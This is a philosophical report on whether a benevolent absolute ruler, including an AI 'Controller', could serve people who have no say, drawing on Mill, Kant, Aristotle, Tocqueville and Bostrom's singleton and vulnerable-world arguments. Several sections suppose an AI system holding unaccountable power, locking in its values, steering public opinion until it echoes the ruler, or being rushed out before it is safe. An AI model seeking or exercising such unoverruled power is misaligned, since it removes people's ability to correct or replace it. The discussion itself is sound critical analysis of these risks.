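# Whether a benevolent ruler can secure good outcomes for people who have no say

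## The question and the argument it tests

A benevolent despot is a ruler who holds absolute power and uses it for the good of their subjects. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether such a ruler would be worth having, and for most of that time they had kings in mind. Artificial intelligence has revived the question because an AI system, or a few people controlling one, might gain more power over a population than any king had. Such a ruler might also have more of the knowledge and steadiness that a good king would need.

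Suppose a country gets a benevolent ruler. Within twenty years, nobody is poor, and the diseases that used to kill most people are gone. The police beat no one. People live where they like, marry whom they like, and worship or not as they please. But they cannot question the ruler's decisions, and they have no election, court or other procedure for replacing the ruler. Most of them do not mind. What, if anything, is wrong with this arrangement?

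Some people will answer that nothing is. Others will say that the story could not happen, because no ruler would know enough to do all this or would stay kind for so long with nobody to fear. Still others will accept the story as told but think the people in it have lost something anyway. Doubts about whether the story could happen depend on facts about rulers, so a person might have them about every human king but not about a machine. The belief that people lose something even if it does happen is harder to dispel, because it doesn't depend on how good the ruler is.

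In this report, a population's Controller is the person, group or AI system that makes the final decisions for it and that it cannot overrule. A Controller is benevolent if it sincerely aims at the good of the governed, even if it is wrong about what is good for them or fails to achieve it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described a "good despot" as an absolute ruler who oppresses no one and manages all common affairs on the people's behalf. He reported that people in Britain had long said despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot, a view he thought badly wrong.

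### The four premises

The saying is a conclusion without an argument. To reach it, a defender of the good despot needs something like the following:

1. Knowledge: the Controller knows what is good for people and how to bring it about.
2. Service: the Controller goes on serving them.
3. Values: the Controller's idea of the good is right, or something corrects it where it is wrong.
4. No loss: people who take no part in governing lose nothing that counts.

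If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, and these people could not do better by having a say. Having a say is useful when it gives rulers information they lack, gives them a reason to stay loyal, or corrects a mistaken ideal. A Controller that satisfies the premises about knowledge, service and values needs none of these. A say might also be worth having for its own sake, or for its effect on the people who exercise it, but under the no-loss premise neither counts.

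The premise about knowledge is separate from the premise about values, though the two can look alike. A doctor may know exactly which treatment will add two years to a patient's life and still judge the result by the wrong standard, thinking that two more years in hospital are better for this patient than one at home.

The argument also needs all four of its premises to be true. If each is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. A false premise would remove the argument's support for its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true of a particular country. A Controller that falls somewhat short on knowledge could govern better than a corrupt parliament, so much depends on what government people would otherwise have.

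Frederick II of Prussia, himself an absolute king, wrote in *Forms of Government and the Duties of Rulers* (1777) that a sovereign must have "exact and detailed knowledge" of the country's strong and weak points, its resources, its commerce and the character of its people. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field, seems better placed than any king to meet this high standard. But ability may not be enough. Aristotle observed in the *Politics* that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, and that a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

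Service raises one worry about corruption and another about succession. Aristotle asked what happens when a king's children are no better than anyone else, and thought it too much to expect of human nature that the king would pass them over. The worry about corruption is older. In a myth Plato tells in the *Laws*, the god Cronus knew that no human being could hold supreme power without growing insolent and unjust, so he put beings of a more divine race in charge of the cities, as people take charge of their flocks. An AI Controller would be the nearest thing yet to Cronus's solution. It need not die or share human ambitions, although nothing guarantees that it would lack them.

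Developers might try to keep such a system corrigible, which means that it lets authorised people correct it, change it or shut it down. The people with the authority to correct a fully corrigible system hold the final power, so they are the Controller, not the system. If they are a handful of executives whom nobody else can overrule, the old worry about human nature still fully applies.

A Controller that never dies helps with succession, but its permanence makes the values premise harder to satisfy. When a king with a mistaken ideal dies, the next king may have a different one. An undying Controller with a mistaken ideal could produce lock-in, a state in which a set of values or institutions can no longer change, for a very long time or forever. The chance of a mistake is not small, given how much people disagree about what a good life is. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant took that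 disagreement as a reason to keep happiness out of the foundations of law. He argued that nobody may compel others to be happy according to his own conception of their welfare.

Kant's objection also applies to the no-loss premise. He imagined a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats small children, relying on its own judgement of how they ought to be happy, and he called it "the greatest conceivable despotism". He objected that the subjects would have no rights, however well the government treated them. Later philosophers describe part of this complaint as domination, which means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is ever used. The people in the story above suffer no interference, but the ruler still dominates all of them. Aristotle had a different loss in mind. He argued that public offices are posts of honour, so if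 the good always hold them, everyone else goes without honour, and if the one best man holds them all, even more people go without it.

### Distinctions the argument needs

Benevolence is neither enough for good results nor strictly necessary for them. Frederick II held that a ruler's ignorance causes as much suffering as a ruler's malice. His contemporary Joseph II, the Habsburg emperor, widened religious toleration and tried to improve the legal position of the peasants. He met strong opposition and, according to the American foundation Liberty Fund (2024), eventually judged his own efforts a failure. Rulers can also do good out of self-interest. In *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought*, Taylor (2006) reads Kant as arguing that monarchs who need money and strength for their wars will find it in their short-run interest to free the press, tolerate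 education and hand over some power to representatives, and that they will gradually end their own absolute rule by doing so. Anyone defending the good despot therefore has to explain what benevolence adds.

A single authority can still be accountable. Where an elected parliament can make any law it likes, the country has one final lawmaker, but voters can dismiss its members. Similarly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democracy or a despotism. Concentration of power is a narrower idea, meaning that one person or a small group makes the important decisions without effective checks. Accountability is easy to overlook, as Aristotle's classification of governments shows. He sorted them by whether one, a few or many people rule, and by whether they rule for the common interest or their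 own. Under this scheme, a benevolent Controller is a true king whether or not anybody could dismiss it.

Private liberty is a person's freedom to run his or her own life, while the agency of the governed is people's power to affect how their rulers govern them. The inhabitants of the imagined country have a great deal of private liberty but no power over their rulers. Real societies have given some of their people both and others only private liberty, and Kant did the same despite his hostility to paternal government. He gave every subject equal protection under the law but restricted the vote to men who were their own masters, which excluded all women, as well as domestic servants, shop assistants, labourers and barbers. He called these people "co-beneficiaries" of the laws, which protected them but which they had no part in making.

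People can have different degrees of agency. One is voice, which lets them tell the ruler what they think but gives them no power to make the ruler act on it. Kant's enlightened monarch grants his subjects this much: "Argue as much as you will and about what you will; only obey!" Taylor explains that Kant could accept this arrangement for a time because a half-enlightened public with political power would censor ideas that offended it and deal too weakly with disorder, which would stop its slow progress in learning to think.

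A veto is stronger than voice because it lets people block a decision, though not make one, and the power to remove the ruler is stronger still. Aristotle reports that Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, gave ordinary citizens the power to elect officials and call them to account, but did not let them hold office singly. People can have a stronger power without the weaker ones. An electorate without free discussion, for example, may be able to remove a ruler but have little idea whether it should. People who have only voice live under a Controller. Those who can veto war and taxation live under one in everything else, and those who can remove the ruler do not live under one.

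Philosophers give three main accounts of what makes an outcome good. One is that an outcome is good to the extent that people's experience is pleasant and free from suffering. Another is that it is good to the extent that people get what they prefer. The third, the objective-list account, is that it is good to the extent that people have certain things worth having whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as knowledge and friendship. The choice of account affects the no-loss premise most. If only experience counts, a contented population without a vote has lost nothing. If preferences count, whether it has lost something depends on whether people want a say. On an objective-list account, it may have lost something even if people do not want a say, because the list may include self-government.

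Plato touched on the difficulty in the *Statesman*, where a speaker asks whether people in the age of Cronus, who had every need supplied, were happier than people are now. He thinks they were immeasurably happier if they spent their leisure on philosophy, but allows that they may merely have eaten and drunk their fill and gossiped with the animals. They would be equally comfortable in both cases, so he must be judging their happiness by more than comfort.

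### Plato, Aristotle and the enlightened monarchs

In Plato's *Republic*, the classic case for rule by the wise, Socrates says that cities will never have rest from their evils until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. He bases the right to rule on knowledge. Most people have only opinions about the many things that look just from one side and unjust from another, while the philosopher knows justice itself, and nobody would choose a blind guardian over one who can see. On this view, some people are fit by nature to lead and the rest are meant to follow. Aristotle thought that if one man surpassed everyone else in virtue beyond comparison, he would be like "a God among men", and the others should gladly obey him as king for life. Where people were closer in merit, Aristotle leaned towards rule by the many. Many ordinary people may judge better together than a few good ones,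 he argued, just as a feast to which many contribute beats a dinner from a single purse, and a large group is harder to corrupt. He doubted that this held for every population. His answer depends on how far the ruler surpasses the ruled. A superintelligence could surpass people in ability by far more than any king has surpassed his subjects, but Aristotle's case for kingship also required virtue.

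In the eighteenth century several monarchs claimed to govern by the ideas of the Enlightenment and for their subjects' welfare, which historians call enlightened absolutism. Frederick II described the sovereign as "merely the principal servant of the State", who should be able to account for his stewardship to the citizens at any moment, but he proposed no way for them to demand that account. Darmstaedter, a historian of Frederick's rule, sums up its principle as "Everything for the People" and locates its ethical content in the sovereign's use of state power, not in anything the people did. The results were mixed. Catherine II of Russia modernised her government and promoted culture, but Liberty Fund notes that she left serfdom basically untouched. The philosophers around these courts were less devoted to absolutism than their reputation suggests. Wootton (2022) argues that Voltaire worked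 with absolute rulers for most of his career but never defended absolute rule in principle. Denis Diderot, the editor of the *Encyclopédie*, owed his financial comfort to Catherine, who had bought his library and paid him a pension. Yet in his 1774 commentary on her plan for a new code of laws, he observed that she had given up the name of despot but was still one. *La conception de la volonté générale chez Diderot* (1991) reports that she nearly choked with rage when she finally read it in 1785.

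## Mill's case against the good despot

Diderot complained that Catherine II was still a despot. Mill went further and argued that even a despot who kept every promise would harm the people under him. His reasons, in chapter III of *Considerations on Representative Government*, come down to six steps:

1. A government is good to the extent that it manages common affairs well and improves the people it governs.
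2. People's interests are safe only if they are able and willing to stand up for those interests themselves.
3. A country prospers more, and more widely, when more people put more kinds of energy into it.
4. People develop their intelligence and their concern for others by using them where they can make a difference.
5. Under an absolute ruler, ordinary people cannot make a difference to common affairs.
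6. An absolute ruler who lets them make a difference must either stop being absolute or take the permission back.

Mill concluded that the best government, for any people able to run it, gives every citizen a voice in the final decisions and an occasional public job. This directly contradicts the no-loss premise. His claim about interests also casts doubt on the premises about knowledge and values, because he thought sincere rulers would misjudge what other people need.

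### A ruler who sees everything

Mill grants, for the sake of argument, that absolute power in the hands of an eminent person would produce good laws, honest courts, light taxes and the best people in every post. But he points out that this assumes a great deal. The king would have to know, correctly and in detail, what every branch of the administration was doing in every district, and supervise it all with no more hours in the day than a labourer has. Failing that, he would have to be able to pick out a large number of honest and able subjects to work under supervision, and a few he could trust to work without it and to supervise the rest. Mill could hardly imagine anybody taking on such a task except to escape some intolerable evil and prepare the way for something better.

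Mill's main objection applies even to a ruler without the ordinary limits of kings. He imagines "one man of superhuman mental activity" running all the affairs of a people whose minds are passive, and thinks this is bad even if the man runs them perfectly. So a reader who believes that a machine could do what no king could do still has to answer Mill's objection.

In Chapter II, Mill also concedes that the best rules on property, evidence or taxation are much the same under a free government and an absolute one, though an absolute monarch is less likely to adopt them. He thought forms of government differ far more in how they train the people who live under them.

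### How sincere rulers overlook people

Mill grants that a despot might manage affairs perfectly, but he later takes back part of this concession. He argues that even well-meaning rulers will neglect people without power, and his argument doesn't depend on rulers being selfish. When nobody is present to defend the excluded, rulers tend to overlook their interests, and when rulers do consider those interests, they see them very differently from the way the excluded do.

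Mill's example is the Parliament of his own day, in which working people had no direct part. He did not think that the classes in power wished to sacrifice the workers. He doubted that any rulers in history had more sincerely wanted to do their duty by the poor, and if anything he found them too lavish with their help. Yet he asked whether Parliament ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". He doubted, for instance, that any leading member of either House saw merit in the workers' case on strikes. Mill claimed only that the workers' view was sometimes as near the truth as their employers'. But he thought members would have had to argue the question far less superficially if strikers had been able to make themselves heard in Parliament.

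A kind ruler who regularly asked workers for their views would avoid some of these mistakes. But people look for correction when they suspect they are wrong, and by Mill's account the leading members of Parliament had no such suspicion. Workers with votes could have forced them to consider the subject. This seems to me the right way to read the example, although it is weak evidence because it rests on one man's impression of one parliament on one subject.

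Mill offers more historical evidence for his claim about prosperity, but his examples are selective. He compares the cities of ancient Greece with the provinces of the Persian empire, and the self-governing towns of Italy, Germany and Flanders with Europe's feudal kingdoms. For later centuries he compares the Swiss, the Dutch and the English with the Austrians and with the French before their revolution. In each pair the freer side was richer, and he thought the difference too obvious to deny. But he admits that these states gave the benefits of freedom to only part of their people, so they cannot show what happens when everyone shares in those benefits. He also does not consider whether wealth came first and helped the towns win their freedom.

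Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, is a more telling example because he meant well. His regulations tied the main French manufactures to fixed processes. Mill argues that a bad despot may leave people alone once he has provided for his own pleasures, while a good one insists on making them do their own work in a better way than they know. A ruler's benevolence can therefore lead him to interfere more, which can stop people from finding improvements he never thought of.

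### What happens to people with nothing to decide

Mill asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He argues first that few people will take the trouble to think hard about a public question if nothing can come of their conclusions. The mildest despot may let people make suggestions, but only those with an established reputation can hope that the people in charge will hear of their suggestions, let alone act on them. Everyone else will know about public affairs the way people who have never handled a tool know about a craft.

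Sympathy shrinks for a similar reason. Mill thought that people come to care about the things they act for, so someone who has nothing to do for his country will not care about it. He repeated an old saying that a despotism contains at most one patriot, the despot himself. He expected even religion to narrow into each believer's concern for his own salvation, rather than lift people's minds above their own affairs.

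None of this requires the ruler to frighten anybody. Mill argued that people give up more surely when they are certain their efforts will fail than when somebody discourages them. The people in the imagined country without poverty or police brutality are in this position, because they could campaign against a decision all their lives without being punished but have no procedure for changing it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill compared mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. A good despot would find it hard to accept his conclusion that citizens should sometimes do a job themselves, even though officials would do it better, because of what they learn from it. This learning was his main reason for valuing trial by jury, and he gave the same reason for local self-government and volunteer-run charities.

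In the later book he explains what they learn. Most people's work is routine, and they do it for themselves and their families. A shopkeeper on a jury has to weigh interests that are not his own and decide by some rule other than his preferences, usually beside people with more experience of doing so. Mill thought juries and parish offices made lower-middle-class Englishmen very different from people who had only had to "drive a quill, or sell goods over a counter". He also thought sitting in the courts and the assembly had raised the average Athenian citizen above the average person in any other society, ancient or modern. As proof he cited the histories of Greece and the quality of the speeches that Athenian orators thought would move such an audience. Social scientists have since run stricter tests of the claim that participation improves people.

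### The despot who allows free speech

Mill imagines a despot who permits a free press, lets towns run their own affairs and consults elected councils, but keeps control of taxation and the final word on every law. People would then have public questions to think about and somewhere to discuss them, and much of the harm of despotism would disappear. But people who can form their own opinions will eventually disagree with the ruler. If he gives way to the majority, he becomes a constitutional king, except that nobody can remove him. If he refuses, he must silence the opposition or face a permanent quarrel with the nation, which Mill thought could end only with the monarch giving in or giving up his place. Even while he is indulgent, his subjects know that they are free only because he allows it.

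Kant's enlightened monarch, who lets his subjects argue as long as they obey, faces the same problem. Taylor thinks Kant foresaw it. As people learn to reason freely about science and religion, they start to ask why political authority should be exempt. Kant could accept this more calmly than Mill's despot, because he valued enlightened absolutism only as a stage that would bring about its own end.

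Mill says that educating the people would be a despot's best excuse for his power, but that any education which aims to make them more than machines will eventually lead them to demand control of their own actions. He notes that even a Jesuit education gave the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy an appetite for freedom. A despot who keeps his subjects ignorant therefore has a weak claim to be good, but educating them prepares them to replace him.

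Mill's dilemma leaves out some cases. He says that public opinion must be either with the monarch or against him, but he considers only the monarch whom it opposes. Every government displeases many people, as he says, but it does not follow that every government displeases most people about most things. A ruler who governed well and explained himself well might go for decades without meeting a hostile majority on anything he cared about. He might also give way on schools and hold firm on the army. Mill is right that a ruler who always gives way is no longer a despot, but he gives no reason why a ruler who seldom has to give way could not last.

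Mill's most surprising claim is that, in a country "at all advanced in civilization", a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. The harm he has in mind is that kindness relaxes people, so that they cannot resist the next ruler, who may not be kind. His example is Rome, where he thinks nearly two generations of "mild slavery" under the emperor Augustus left people without the spirit to rebel against his hated successor, Tiberius. This is plausible, but the Romans' recent history of civil war or the emperor's command of the army might also have kept them quiet, and Mill's example gives no way to separate these causes.

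### Dictators, leading-strings and the East India Company

Mill thought a free people in extreme danger could give someone absolute power for a strictly limited time, provided that the dictator used all of it to remove whatever kept the nation from being free. His examples were Solon and Pittacus, two lawgivers of ancient Greece.

Mill made a much larger exception for peoples he called backward. He believed that self-government suits only peoples who have reached a certain stage, and that a people that has not yet learned to obey any law needs a ruler who can make it obey. He described one such form of government as "leading-strings", the straps parents used to steady a child learning to walk, and gave the Incas of Peru and the Jesuits of Paraguay as examples. He added that leading-strings are acceptable only as a way of teaching people to walk alone. He warned that the rulers of Egypt and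 China had brought their peoples some distance and then left them at "a permanent halt" because the people lacked the mental liberty to go further.

In *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, Chiu and Taylor (2011) piece together from several of Mill's books how a despot would train his people to run the country without him. He first teaches obedience and steady work, and at this stage Mill was willing to excuse even slavery. Next he replaces personal commands with general laws. Chiu and Taylor suggest that giving peasants secure tenure at a fixed rent would suit this stage, since farmers who keep the gains from their own planning learn prudence and self-control. The despot then strengthens his own position by encouraging his subjects to resist local lords, and gets them used to thinking about the whole country. Eventually he invites their representatives to advise him, without yet giving them power.

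Chiu and Taylor find in Mill only a partial answer to why any despot would do this. He hints that rivalry sometimes leads a ruler to it, as when a king who needs the people's help against the nobles ends up making the people stronger. He has less to say about why foreign rulers would do it. He relied on their sense of duty, and on the hope that Britain would leave India to the trained officials of the East India Company, who had no English voters to please. Mill had worked for the Company for about half his life, and Parliament had already removed its authority in 1858. Chiu and Taylor object that expertise and a secure job do not make officials want what their subjects want. They also note that Mill recognized this problem in marriage. In *The Subjection of Women* he described power over dependants as a nursery of vices, and husbands at least often have some affection for the people they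 rule.

Several political theorists have attacked the exception. Chiu and Taylor report Uday Mehta's charge that Mill put progress ahead of consent, and Jennifer Pitts's charge that he avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse. Bhikhu Parekh accuses him of wanting to force a single vision of the good life on everyone. Tunick (2006) defends Mill against Parekh's charge in *Tolerant Imperialism*, arguing that by civilising a people Mill meant giving them the rule of law and habits of cooperation, and that he was ready to tolerate customs he thought illiberal. But Tunick distinguishes the empire Mill defended from the one most historians describe. The Company's rice monopolies, for instance, contributed to the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed a third of the population.

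Mill knew a good deal about how well-meant rule had gone wrong in India. Chiu and Taylor retell his account of the land settlement in Bengal, where British administrators set out to protect farmers from arbitrary demands. They mistook the zamindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for landowners on the English pattern and gave them a landowner's powers. The new landlords did nothing to improve their estates and lived off the farmers. Mill blamed the difficulty ordinary minds have in imagining a society unlike their own. This case is much better evidence for his view of sincere rulers than the debate over strikes, and it comes from the kind of government he exempted from his argument. Mill wrote that the government of one people by another "does not and can not exist", but he still recommended that experts attempt it.

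Any Controller that claims to be preparing people for freedom faces a further difficulty, because somebody has to decide when they are ready. Under Mill's scheme the ruler decides, and loses power by saying yes. As Chiu and Taylor explain, Mill thought that despotism lost its justification once people could improve through free and equal discussion. People do not lose that ability when something cleverer than them arrives. By Mill's test, then, a superintelligence would not be justified in ruling such people even if it surpassed everybody by more than he believed the British surpassed the Indians.

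### Kant's father and Tocqueville's shepherd

Mill's argument is about consequences, so facts could refute it. If a good despot's subjects were lively, public-spirited and well governed, Mill would have few objections left. Kant would still object that they had no rights, even if they had agreed to the arrangement. On his view nobody can sign away all his rights, because that would include the right to make contracts, and the agreement would cancel itself. So for Kant it makes no difference that most people in the imagined country do not mind.

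Kant's objection condemns the benevolent despot more firmly than Mill's does, yet it gives the people no means of resisting him. Kant tells lawmakers to pass only laws to which a whole people could possibly agree, but he makes the head of state the one person whom nobody may coerce. If a law threatens the people's happiness, they "can do nothing but obey". His objection concerns what rulers owe the people, so anyone who wants the people to have power over their rulers needs a further argument.

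The French writer Tocqueville, in *Democracy In America*, was closer to Mill. He expected that if despotism came to democratic nations it would be mild, and that it would "degrade men without tormenting them". He pictured a crowd of similar people, each absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures. Above them stands a power that provides for their security, manages their main concerns and directs their work. Unlike a parent, it keeps them children instead of preparing them for adulthood. Eventually the nation becomes a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd. Mill also used the image of a flock of sheep, "innocently nibbling the grass side by side", to describe life without public duties.

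Unlike Mill, Tocqueville thought the damage came especially from control over small matters. A ruler who demands obedience on a few great occasions troubles few people, while one who regulates daily life thwarts everyone constantly until they stop using their will. By this standard the imagined country, where people live and marry as they like, is better off than Mill would allow. But Tocqueville thought elections were a poor protection. People can leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then return to it, and those who have lost the habit of running their own affairs will choose badly. He still thought an elected guardian far better than one who answers to nobody. His remedies included elected local bodies, private associations, a free press and strong courts.

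Tocqueville also explained why no earlier ruler had tried to direct each subject personally. The Roman emperors had enormous power, but most of their provinces had separate administrations, and the details of daily life were largely beyond the emperors' control. He argued that any ruler who had wanted such control would soon have been limited by a lack of information and the defects of his administration. Both obstacles would be smaller for an AI system that could follow millions of lives at once.

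### National character and private life

Parts of Mill's case rest on stereotypes. He tried to show that passive people can do harm, because those who desire things without striving for them become envious. As evidence, he called "Orientals" the most envious people in the world, put some southern Europeans next, and praised the "self-helping and struggling Anglo-Saxons" for the opposite qualities. He blamed despotism and Catholicism for French habits of endurance. He had no measure of envy and no way to separate the effects of government from other causes. Without these stereotypes, his argument loses the link between political passivity and envy, and much of the support for his prediction that a free nation under a despot will sink within a few generations into what he called "the Oriental state". His claim that people get better at what they practise does not depend on these stereotypes.

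Some of Mill's own historical evidence weakens his case. He considered the Jews the most progressive people of antiquity after the Greeks, although they lived under an absolute monarchy and a priesthood. He credited the prophets, whose sacred character generally protected them when they denounced kings and priests. In the terms used here, the prophets had voice, but the people had no regular way to remove the king. If Mill was right about the prophets, protected critics can keep a nation from stagnating even when it doesn't control its ruler. Mill also wrote in *On Liberty* that even despotism does not do its worst while individuality survives under it, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that gentler despotism is more harmful.

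Mill expected passivity in politics to spread to science, work and art, with exceptions. He allowed that a despotism might have scholars who study nature for its uses or for pleasure, as well as trained officials and often a capable army. Running a household would also preserve some practical ability. He thought everyone else would turn to material interests and, once those were satisfied, to the "amusement and ornamentation of private life".

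Mill's own explanation suggests that the damage would be narrower. If people stop thinking because their thoughts have no effect, they should keep thinking wherever their thoughts still matter. A chemist's experiment works or fails regardless of who governs, and a painter can finish a picture without a change in the law. The French philosophers whom the Jesuits had taught worked under an absolute monarchy. Chiu and Taylor show that in *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill thought peasant ownership did more than any other system of farming for people's intelligence and foresight. He attributed this to the peasants' having many interests of their own, none of which they could neglect. These farmers need secure property, which a despot can give them.

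So we should expect passivity to spread mainly to work whose results the ruler controls. That would include Colbert's workshops and any history, philosophy or satire that comes too close to politics. On Mill's account, private work does not give people practice in thinking about the interests of strangers, and even the farmers he admired were in danger of caring too much about money.

### If the ruler is not human

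An AI Controller would escape several of these objections. It would not be short of time. It might also supply most of a country's energy and invention itself, in which case an idle population would do little harm to prosperity. The claim about overlooked interests is harder to dismiss, although an AI system could interview every striker in the country, which no Parliament did. Mill wrote that colonial officials could not judge from their own feelings how something would affect the people they governed, and had to learn slowly what any native knew almost by instinct. An AI system would be more foreign to the people it governed than any colonial official. It might learn much faster, but it would still have to decide how much each person's complaint should count.

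The dilemma about free opinion changes more. Mill was sure that a monarch at odds with his people would lose, and kings did depend on their subjects for taxes and soldiers. A ruler that needed neither could let the quarrel go on forever. It might also be so persuasive that public opinion merely echoed the government, which Mill hoped a free press would prevent. The danger he saw in Augustus would also take a different form. An undying ruler has no successor, but its aims might change, or someone might seize control of it, and whoever did would find a population with no practice in resisting.

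Mill's account of character holds up best because it depends on people knowing that their conclusions will change nothing, whatever kind of ruler they have. An AI Controller could make this worse. Under a king, a person of proven ability could at least hope that the court would listen, but nobody would have much to teach a ruler that outthought everyone. Mill also believed that a governing body stays capable only if equally able people outside it watch and criticize it, and nobody would be able enough to do that for a superintelligence. Private life might also stop making up for people's exclusion from government if the same machines did the farming and the chemistry.

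In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a similar case, in which "automatons in human form" build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own day for them, though he considered those people starved specimens of what human beings could be. A reader who thinks that only pleasant experience matters will not accept this value judgment. Mill also argued, more practically, that a state with "small men" can accomplish nothing great, but capable machines would undercut that argument. His remaining case is that an active life is better in itself and that active people are useful if the ruler ever goes wrong.

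A benevolent AI Controller that accepted all this could try to give people the practice they need by setting up juries and town councils and leaving real decisions to them. But people would learn from these only if the Controller let their mistakes stand, even when it foresaw that somebody would be hurt. The Controller might find this hard, since even Colbert, who knew far less about weaving than it would, could not leave the weavers alone.

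## The singleton: one authority over the whole world

Mill judged his despot by how he affected the people of one country. Another argument for a single ruler concerns what countries do to each other. Even well-governed countries may build weapons because their neighbours are building them, and one authority over all of them could stop this. This argument is useful to a defender of the good despot because it does not depend on the claim that ordinary people are unfit to govern.

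### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the single agency at the top of a singleton at least two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power, and even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

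The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It could also be a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it could take over the world. Bostrom even counts a moral code. If the code requires its followers to favour one another, and they can easily check who follows it, then once enough people have joined, everyone else has a selfish reason to join too. The code might then coordinate the whole world without any government.

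A singleton can also be democratic. Bostrom says that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals, and that it could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does. A world republic whose voters can dismiss its government is therefore a singleton without a Controller. An island king whom nobody can overrule is a Controller, but his rule is not a singleton because it doesn't cover the world. Even a democratic singleton could always stop a province from leaving, which is a power no government has over the whole world today.

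Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks this more likely than not. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and to technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection that would make central control easier. The trend is weak evidence, since large units also break up, as the European empires did after 1945. Bostrom also notes that cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to form. A big lead in AI could produce a singleton quickly, but the lead might not last long enough. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists what might follow the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as people in all areas. The first possibility it lists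 is that not much happens because competitors soon catch up.

### What an enforcer changes

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly but all of them end up worse off. An arms race is the standard example. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each would most like to be the only one with the weapon, and least like the other to be the only one with it. Both would prefer neither having it to both having it, because weapons are expensive and someone might use them. The table shows each state's score for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

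| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. They may promise each other to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the promise.

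Now add an authority that takes two points from any state that builds.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by holding back whatever B does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. Both states hold back, and the authority never has to punish anyone. Any penalty above one point would have been enough if the authority always caught the builder. If its inspectors found only half of all secret programmes, the penalty would have to be more than two points.

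The authority has to detect building and punish it reliably, but the scores in these tables don't depend on its motives or on whether the people of A and B elected it. The example supports having an enforcer, but a defender of the good despot still has to explain why nobody should be able to overrule that enforcer.

Bostrom gives other examples that would arise over much longer periods. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, competitors without a singleton burn up resources that all of them might have shared. Evolution could also go badly without anyone intending it. Suppose one community spends everything on growth and grows by 3 percent a year, while another spends part of its income on music and leisure and grows by 2 percent. If they start out equal, the first will be about 130 times as large as the second after 500 years. The habits that spread fastest may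 not be the ones that make life worth living. A singleton could change which habits spread, for instance by taxing the first community's growth, whereas a single country that tried this at home would fall behind.

### Technologies a divided world might not survive

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the need for coordination look more urgent. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (inventions that help people) or grey (inventions that do some harm or have mixed results). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

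To show how a discovery could ruin civilisation, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. A few hundred people who wanted to destroy a city, out of several billion, would have been enough to ruin civilisation. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a bomb actually takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

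He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

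A world authority would help most with the dangers that come from states. During the Cold War, missile submarines allowed each superpower to strike back after an attack, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. If someone had found an easy way to track the submarines, each side would have had reason to fear being destroyed if it waited. A world authority could order both sides to disarm, and it could send inspectors to check. It could also force every country to cut emissions if the climate were several times more sensitive to them than it is. The main protection against lone killers with easily obtained weapons is policing within each country, and the authority would need to make sure that no country neglected it. It would help least with an accident that nobody foresaw, since a united world would have gone ahead with the experiment too.

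Rivalry can also push people to take a risk they know about. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted the world to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. He thinks a race to build superintelligence could force the leading developer into a similar choice between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

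The protection could be very intrusive. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, AI systems interpret the recordings as they come in, and officers investigate anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He doesn't recommend it. He says it could help despots put down rebellions, and that he has weighed only one of several considerations. How much the hypothesis supports a world authority depends on how likely black balls are, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

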